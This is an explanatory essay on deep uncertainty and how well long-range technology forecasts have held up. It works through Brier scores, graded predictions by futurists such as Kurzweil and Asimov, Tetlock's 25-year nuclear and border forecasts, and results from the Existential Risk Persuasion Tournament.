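# Deep uncertainty about technological progress, long-range forecasts and precaution

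## What deep uncertainty is, and the two questions it raises

Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. Policy analysts use the term for problems such as climate change, where a choice made now has consequences for decades. Technology raises the same difficulty because a long-range forecast, meaning one that looks ten or more years ahead, depends on inventions that nobody has made yet and on decisions that other people will make later.

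Most arguments about such forecasts contain two inferences, which people tend to treat as one. The first is that we should have low confidence about distant outcomes, because past forecasts have a poor record and technology changes quickly. The second is from low confidence to a conclusion about preparing. Some people reason that there is little point in doing much because nobody knows what is coming, while others conclude from the same ignorance that people should take care.

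In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the policy research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) described the do-little version as a social habit in which the long history of failed forecasts encourages a belief that thinking about the far future is pointless, so concern for the long term finds no practical outlet. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) added in *Shaping the Future* that people facing uncertainty often do nothing, or do things that worsen the long-term outlook. Both accounts are observations rather than measurements, and come from people with a planning method to recommend. The take-care version appears in *How to think about an uncertain future*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous weeatquince on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Weeatquince compared military planning, nuclear safety guidance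 and risk management in banks, and thought that most approaches to uncertainty seem to steer people towards preventing extreme risks, but admits that the history behind the comparison is hazy. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in 2023 about how this step applies to AI.

Ignorance alone supports neither conclusion. It is easy to confuse low confidence in a forecast with a low probability of the event. If experts predict mines on the Moon by 2000 and no mines appear, we have reason to trust such experts less. But Lempert and colleagues also counted the famous declarations that humans would never fly among the failures. A bad record is a reason to doubt confident denials as well as confident promises, and doubting both does not show that the event is improbable.

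People can choose a long-term policy sensibly without knowing in detail what the following decades will bring. Lempert and colleagues at RAND pointed to the Western policy of containing the Soviet Union, which they judged to have worked almost exactly as intended after 40 years, and to the incentives that US policymakers offered in the late 1860s for railroads across the continent. Two successes picked out afterwards are little evidence of how often such plans work, and Lempert and colleagues gave luck some of the credit for containment.

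### Terms for judging a forecast

A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If her forecasts are well calibrated, it will rain on about seven in ten of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

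People commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist (Brier, 1950). The score is the average of (*p* − *x*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it comes true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% and sees nine come true averages 0.09. If only six come true, she averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to everything. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. A person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 90% to sound decisive.

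A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If rain fell in a town on 200 of the last 1,000 days, the base rate is 20%. The choice of class can mislead badly. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the US population. Their rate was lower because an army has no infants or old people, not because the islands were healthier.

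A baseline is a simple rule to compare a forecaster against, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In the rainy town, a person who says 20% every day is well calibrated and scores 0.16 while knowing nothing about weather. A professional who scores 0.15 there has barely improved on that. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, and so is a good score reported without a baseline.

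Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a house worth $300,000 with a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $600. By this measure alone, a device that removed the danger would be worth buying at $200 a year but not at $2,000. The full procedure, as weeatquince describes it, is to list the options, predict the likelihood and value of each option's possible outcomes, multiply, add up, and choose the option with the highest total.

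All of this works best for events that happen often. Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, and even then one event's score cannot distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists distinguished chances that can be measured from those that cannot well before anyone spoke of deep uncertainty. Knight, an American economist, proposed using "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" when the situation is too nearly unique for them to form such a group.

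He reached this by asking where probabilities come from. Some can be calculated, such as the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, so there is no need to throw it a few hundred thousand times. Others have to come from records, because reasoning from first principles can't reveal how many buildings burn in a given region. With good enough records, a business can treat a danger as an ordinary cost. A champagne producer does not know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the producer can budget for the loss as it does for wages. Knight wrote that a measurable chance of this sort "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

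Another of Knight's examples is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large addition to his factory. His calculations give him an estimate, but there is no set of identical decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong. One could work out what share of factory extensions in general succeeded, but Knight doubted that anyone would act on the answer, because the cases would be only loosely similar. He noted that one could instead look at the same man's past judgments on all sorts of matters and ask how often he had been right. Scoring forecasters over many questions, as people now do with the Brier score, is a formal version of that idea.

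Knight held that objective probabilities do not apply to unique cases, but he thought that a business man still forms a degree of confidence in his estimate, and that his actions depend as much on that confidence as on the estimate itself. Knight even said that when a person faces a single isolated case, whether the chance is measurable makes no difference to how she acts. She turns her opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other odds. His account therefore allows for a credence about an unprecedented event, but there is no group of cases that would let anyone check the number or spread the loss as an insurer does.

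Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year, used examples to show what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather only moderately. Truly uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. For these, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." The war was only two years away when he wrote, so not all of his examples concerned the distant future. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with calculable cases as the exception. Knight also allowed every gradation between his extremes.

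Keynes also said that people have to act regardless, and that they do so as if they had made a proper expected-value calculation. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience justifies and that current prices correctly sum up future prospects, and they copy the majority. Keynes thought these conventions were flimsy and could collapse suddenly. His criticism bears on the do-little inference, because ignoring changes whose character nobody can foresee amounts in practice to betting on the "no change" baseline, though it may feel modest.

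The definition now common in policy analysis comes from Lempert and colleagues, who took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk in which the economist Kenneth Arrow described the position of climate policymakers. They apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the models that describe how the parts of the system affect one another;
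2. the probability distributions for the main variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Each item covers an input that an expected-value calculation needs, so a gap in any of them can stall the calculation. The list goes beyond Knight's distinction by including disputes about value, which better data may not help settle. The words "cannot agree" also go beyond it, because they make deep uncertainty partly a fact about groups. Two ministers may hold firm credences of 5% and 80% and still face deep uncertainty together if neither can give the other a reason to change their mind. Lempert and colleagues went on to propose robust decision making, a search for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures.

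A die roll, next year's rainfall and the state of AI in 2060 show how much these situations differ. With a fair die, everyone agrees on the model and the chance of each face, and the rules of the game set what each result is worth. No one can predict a district's rainfall next year exactly, but a century of records gives a usable distribution, and a farmer can say what a dry year would cost. The records may mislead if the climate is shifting, but the forecaster can check her forecast a year later and adjust.

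People disagree on all three counts about AI in 2060: what drives progress in the field and whether the same causes will still operate; which past inventions, if any, form a fair reference class; and whether a world in which machines do most of the work would be a good one to live in. Keynes could not put probabilities on 1970 from 33 years away, and 2060 is about as far from us.

### Two cases, and what to ask about each

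This report uses two outcomes as examples throughout: AI that can do most human work, and a self-sustaining settlement off Earth, meaning one that would carry on if supplies from Earth stopped. Both have a history in forecasting. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer led an expert panel using the Delphi method, in which members answer questions in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. The panel's projections for 2000 included "high IQ" robotic machines, mining on the Moon and a landing on Mars (presumably by people, since probes had landed there long before then). Lempert and colleagues found that seven of the panel's eight projections for 2000 did not come about as it had conceived them.

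That failure refuted a claim about dates. Whether something will ever happen, when it will happen, and what effects it will have are separate questions, and a person can be confident about one and very unsure about the others. To use invented figures, someone might put 90% on AI eventually doing most human work and only 40% on its doing so by 2060. These estimates are consistent, because the probability of an event by a given date only has to be no higher than the probability of its ever happening. A string of missed dates should make this person trust predicted dates considerably less. It should lower the 90% by a smaller amount, unless the dates were missed because of an obstacle that looks permanent.

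The effects of such AI are also uncertain. Even a person who knew what year it would arrive would not know who would own the systems, what laws would apply to them or how wages would change, because much of that depends on choices people will make at the time. Lempert and colleagues treat this dependence on later decisions as a defining feature of the long term.

The order of confidence may well be different for the settlement. It is seriously doubtful that anyone will ever build one, since it has to be physically possible and somebody has to keep paying for it over a long period. The date is even more doubtful. We can be more confident about one of its effects, because a settlement that does not need Earth could, almost by definition, outlast a disaster confined to Earth. But we can't infer from the definition whether people there would live well or stay on good terms with people on Earth.

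## Checking how past long-range predictions turned out

Most old predictions about technology came without probabilities, though they sometimes included a date. People who check them therefore can't calculate a Brier score, so they use a hit rate, which is the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true. This figure depends heavily on who collects the predictions and decides which ones came true. For the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, graders (including Kurzweil himself) have arrived at hit rates from 7% to 94%.

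### Why old predictions are hard to grade

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be. He was working for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

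The most obvious one is vague wording. Compare two forecasts that he quotes, both for the year 2000:

- From 1980: the world's population will grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion.
- From 1964: automation will have moved on "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines."

The world population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the 1980 forecast was a few per cent too high. A grader only has to choose how much error to allow. The 1964 forecast, evidently from the Delphi panel described earlier, is much harder to grade. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 2000, so whether this forecast passes could depend on how strict the grader is.

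Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967 someone forecast that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

Better wording and better data would fix those two problems, but two others would remain. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who got half her predictions right was well calibrated or far too confident. There is also usually no baseline for judging a hit rate, and a forecaster can get a high one by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years.

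Muehlhauser's other three reasons limit what we could learn even from a reliable hit rate. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since few exercises included a plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most famous ones ever checked. When one method seems to beat another, we can rarely tell why, because the studies are not controlled experiments. Finally, old exercises may not resemble the forecasts we care about now. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly, often about unprecedented events, but many had practised calibration, which few earlier forecasters are likely to have done.

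### What the graders found

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower.

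About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Around 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with less than half in the other fields.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations and described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have put the 100 "very likely" innovations above 83%. The inference seems strong enough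 to call them overconfident, although they also denied that the book was an attempt to predict anything in particular.

The results of Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, look far worse. Their success rate was 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. But Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. An invention predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. One that came in 2003 would fail for being early, whereas Albright's experts could pass anything achieved by 2000. The 14% therefore measures how well people date inventions, and we can't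 compare it with Albright's 45%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which doesn't fit the usual picture of futurists as too optimistic.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study from the same researchers that focused on long-range forecasts (Mullins, 2018). They registered their plan in advance and published a spreadsheet of the forecasts, the source of the population and "high-IQ machines" examples. He still found the results hard to learn from, in particular because he was not convinced by the models of random guessing they used as a comparison. He therefore took examples from the study but did not use it to conclude how accurate the forecasts were.

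Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of the forecasts' accuracy and could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as "quite high" and thought such forecasts could help people manage long-term research.

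They counted a technology as available if a fully tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army used it, which made the forecasts easier to satisfy. But they also treated hedged statements that something might be possible as flat predictions that it would be available, and they published two years before the forecasts fell due. Both choices could have reduced the number of forecasts judged correct. The assessors sometimes disagreed. For example, six gave full marks to a forecast about whether a tank or gun would operate unmanned, while one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero.

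A 2022 project by Arb Research offers a closer comparison with futurists who wrote about AI. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, describes its origin in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and Cowen had replied by asking how good past thinkers were at prediction, leaving aside those who are famous for having been right. So Karnofsky asked Arb to grade the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction.

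Arb gathered about a third of that nonfiction, searched it for predictions, and worked with contractors to score them. The table covers predictions looking 30 or more years ahead and gives correct predictions as a share of those Arb scored as either correct or incorrect.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
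| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Most of the predictions in the table had no clear date, and Arb generally assigned these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The three writers together made 18 difficult predictions about technology that had a definite date and that Arb could resolve, and 11 of them came true.

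The difficulty ratings are uncertain because Arb's scorers had to guess, decades later, how far each prediction departed from what people thought at the time. Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on the rest, the opposite of what one would expect. With only 24 predictions, this may be luck, but predictions may also seem more difficult to someone who knows they came true.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* is a small check on Arb's scoring. He had language models extract and score the predictions in one Asimov newspaper article. Ten of the extracted predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and seven of those got the same score, though Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. Arb's summary, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, is that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

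### Kurzweil's predictions under different graders

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers have graded both. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the 2009 list into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated from true to false. Of their 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions. In a separate group of volunteers, 30% of assessments were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another.

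The list for 2019 did worse. 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 predictions. Of these assessments, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false", with the rest undecided. Slashdot, a technology news site, wrongly reported these figures as shares of the predictions. If we average the assessments for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 round to "true".

The same method also rates only 32 predictions, or 30%, as "false", because averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale from both ends. On either method, far more of the 2019 predictions failed than succeeded.

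The 7% figure comes from a technology blogger who graded well-known futurists in 2022, starting from Wikipedia's list. The blogger counted 4 of 59 Kurzweil predictions as correct, using a list that an associate had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*. Patrick Dixon, a business author, scored 10%, the highest among the futurists with scorable predictions. Predictions by several others, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Gerard O'Neill's forecasts of space settlement also did badly.

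The blogger then looked at people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and suggested that they did better because they knew their subjects deeply. That may be true, but the blogger picked these people from memory, already knowing that they had done well, and most of their predictions covered shorter periods. This illustrates Muehlhauser's point that it is hard to say why some forecasters do better.

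### Why Karnofsky and his critic disagree

Karnofsky judged the overall record of futurists to be fine, based on the results for Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein, Kurzweil, and Kahn and Wiener. The blogger thought it was poor and accused him of rounding up. Some of this disagreement is about who should represent futurists. Karnofsky chose three novelists because they came up when he searched for science fiction's "Big Three", while Wikipedia's list contains people who became known for their visions of the future. Bold visions attract attention whether or not they are accurate, so we might expect the people on that list to do worse.

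The treatment of near misses explains only part of the gap between Karnofsky's results and the blogger's. Karnofsky left out every prediction that Arb had marked as ambiguous or a near miss, while the blogger would count a near miss as a miss. If we count both the ambiguous predictions and the near misses as misses, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. All three scores are still far above those of the blogger's futurists.

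The way a grader reads and divides predictions probably matters more. Arb accepted a statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well" be fully used. The blogger would not have scored it, because nothing could prove it false. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer reported marking the first half false and the second half true. That counts as one hit in two, though the hit amounts to predicting that most local roads would stay as they were. A grader who required the whole prediction to be true would record one miss.

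The score also doesn't account for how hard the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, which contains the instructions for the second group of volunteers, gives "People will breath oxygen" as an example of a prediction to mark true. That rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the resulting score doesn't measure foresight. The volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The blogger found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were generally safe ones like this, while the bold predictions failed.

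At the other extreme, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his resolved public bets. He mostly bets against people who have made rash claims, once at odds of 100 to 1. Choosing such bets takes good judgment, but it would rarely give anyone advance notice of a major change.

Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate and that he is making a judgment call. For his purposes, he thinks even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take his claims about AI seriously, and he expects current AI forecasts to do better because people have put far more work into them. The blogger doubts that the extra work will help, arguing that a detailed model is no better than a hunch if its answer depends on a guessed input. We can't tell from the old records who is right. Whether a forecast deserves attention also depends on what is at stake, as well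 as how often such forecasts come true.

### What 45 hits in 100 can mean

Karnofsky's best point is that we should separate two criticisms of past forecasters. He accepts that they were overconfident but rejects the claim that they could not say anything informative about the future. An example with 100 predictions, 45 of which come true, shows why he is right to separate the two.

If the forecaster gave each prediction a 90% chance, she expected 90 hits and got 45, which is a poor result. Her Brier score is 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45. If she had given each one 45%, she would have been well calibrated, with a score of 0.2475. That is barely better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to everything, so it is not yet evidence that she knew anything.

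To find that out, we need to know how often predictions of this kind come true anyway. Suppose the list consists of ambitious inventions, and only 5% of such ideas work out in the time allowed. A person who knew only this base rate would expect five hits. Forty-five would be very impressive, even if some of the inventions depend on the same breakthrough.

A reader who ignored the forecaster and gave every item on her list 5% would have scored about 0.41, slightly better than the 0.45 she scored at 90% confidence. But a reader who took her list and cut each probability to 45% would have scored 0.2475, far better than either. Her list was therefore informative even though she was overconfident. It would not have been informative if the base rate had been 45%.

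So the distinction is sound, but we can't tell from a hit rate which case applies. There is good evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but weaker evidence that they had insight. Grading their 25 "less likely" innovations as well would be a useful test. If those came true about as often as the 100 "very likely" ones, the ranking was worthless. If they came true much less often, Kahn and Wiener had some ability to distinguish more likely innovations from less likely ones.

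Arb attempted the same comparison by rating the difficulty of predictions. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right and Heinlein 1 of 17, which suggests that Asimov had some insight and Heinlein very little, if hindsight did not distort the ratings too much. Another approach is to have many people answer overlapping sets of questions, so that a statistical model can separate a forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the questions. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this with geopolitical forecasts in *An IRT forecasting model*. Books by individual futurists don't provide the overlapping answers this method needs.

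The better results in computing are mildly encouraging for anyone making claims about AI. Albright found that the computing forecasts in the 1967 list did better than the rest, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data could not explain why. But business computers and cheap communication are very different from machines that do most human work, and the forecasts closest to describing such machines were often among the vaguest.

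### A checklist for claimed track records

1. Find out who chose the forecaster, and whether they already knew the results. A record that someone assembled after a famous success is weak evidence.
2. Ask for the full list of predictions, including the misses and the ones that nobody could score.
3. Check the pass mark. Arriving by a date, arriving close to a date and existing as a prototype are different tests.
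4. Grade a few predictions yourself, first strictly and then leniently. If the hit rate changes a lot, don't rely on the published one.
5. Look for stated confidence. Without it, you can't judge calibration.
6. Estimate what a well-informed person would have scored by assuming "no change" or continuing the trend.
7. Look at the raw data, and make sure you know what the percentage is a percentage of. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced a finding that experts' predictions about AI looked no different from other people's to a mistake in a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

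## Measuring how accuracy falls with distance

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with old predictions by asking people for probabilities, deciding in advance what will count as a hit, and then waiting, which is the hard part. Many forecasts about the next few months or years have been scored, but the evidence on probabilities given 25 years ahead comes mainly from one small study. Its forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead can't be scored yet.

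### Forecasts up to five years ahead

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored probabilities from specialists in world politics, mostly for events one, three or five years ahead. People often cite the book as proof that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly these specialists did.

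The experts struggled to forecast better in their own fields than specialists from other fields did. They also had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of leader or policy, or the state of the economy. But Tetlock's data did not show that they were guessing. Their accuracy fell as the events became more distant, and how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

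The book contains no evidence on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years. It gives a fair reason to ask what an expert adds to a base rate, but using it to dismiss every forecast about 2060 means extrapolating from five years to more than thirty.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked longer-range questions on the side, to 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, and by 2022 he could score the answers. Both times, the forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and gave the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

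Tetlock and his team counted people as experts on a subject if it was a large part of their work. There were 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with 9 experts on borders. The table shows everyone's Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" is the score for always answering 0%. "Base rate" is the score for always answering with the share of cases in which the change occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

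| Question | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three distances, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The experts did better without giving every case a high probability. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

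Error grew with distance on both subjects, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. Tetlock and colleagues therefore say it grew 2.5 times faster for borders. Since both figures are rounded, the exact ratio could be from about 1.8 to 3.7.

Part of this growth occurs because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the "no change" score worse too. If we compare the forecasters with the base rate instead, their error on borders was about a third lower at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear experts' error was about two-thirds lower than the base rate's at 10 years and still about half lower at 25. The experts' knowledge of nuclear weapons was therefore still improving their forecasts at 25 years, when knowledge of borders had mostly stopped helping.

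Another measure, which gives a similar picture, is how often the forecasters gave a higher probability to a case in which the change occurred than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that the nuclear experts' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

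The nuclear experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75% of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. All three later did so. The experts were also less worried about Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, none of which declared. They were wrong about Iran, to which they gave 52%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan carried out tests in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

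The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation and border changes differ in how regular their causes are. A country that wants a bomb has to complete well-defined steps that specialists can watch for. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people can be expert on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once. Treisman's idea also implies that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. His explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them.

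### How far to trust the 25-year results

All the nuclear declarations in the data came from three countries, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, count twice because they appeared in both years' questions. The experts' lead was statistically significant, but the test treated 126 combinations of country, year and distance as separate observations, which overstates the amount of evidence.

Tetlock's team also chose questions about slow-moving variables, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and attributed the success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." AI improves every few months, so we can't assume that forecasts about it will be as accurate as the nuclear experts' forecasts were.

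Forecasters had to answer on a coarse scale of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, rounding down if they felt closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, because answering 0% instead of 4% about something that doesn't happen improves the score by only 0.0016. But someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs to know whether "zero" means 4% or one in a million.

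Luck is harder to rule out, because history only happens once. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts for an imagined history in which Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya all acquired nuclear weapons. Everyone scored much worse, and the experts' lead shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that their advantage did not depend entirely on a few events that could easily have gone the other way. We can't infer from it how experts would do on another subject or in a more turbulent period.

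Despite these weaknesses, the study is enough to reject the claim that nobody can ever forecast anything 25 years ahead, though not to establish how often people can.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest scored exercise that also asked about the distant future ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and most of the rest were experts on particular threats. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

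By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Those forecasts covered no more than about three years, so they can't yet show how accuracy falls over decades, but they show which way people erred about two kinds of technology.

Participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given these results a 9.3% chance in mathematics, 7.2% in general knowledge and 20.1% in reading, while domain experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

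An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so one such miss proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, but they are not independent evidence, because the same advances in AI probably contributed to all of them. Anyone who misjudged the general pace of progress would have been wrong on every question.

Participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

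The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. As a result, their errors were smaller for AI but larger for hydrogen and carbon capture. Marking down the AI experts' forecasts because experts had overestimated progress in hydrogen would have made those forecasts worse.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues".

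The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly, and a forecast of "no change" does very well on both. But that forecast misses the unlikely events that do happen, so the result is a poor reason to rely on "no change" when the question is whether something new will happen.

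Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. Averaging also helped in the 25-year study, especially at the longest distance, where individual errors were largest and could partly cancel out. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, as the AI questions illustrate.

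### Why short-run accuracy did not settle the argument about long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on the scored questions would show whose forecasts to believe on the unscored ones. The specialists thought existential threats were more likely than the superforecasters did, and the gap was especially wide for long-run threats from AI. If the more accurate participants had mostly taken one side, that would have been useful evidence in its favour.

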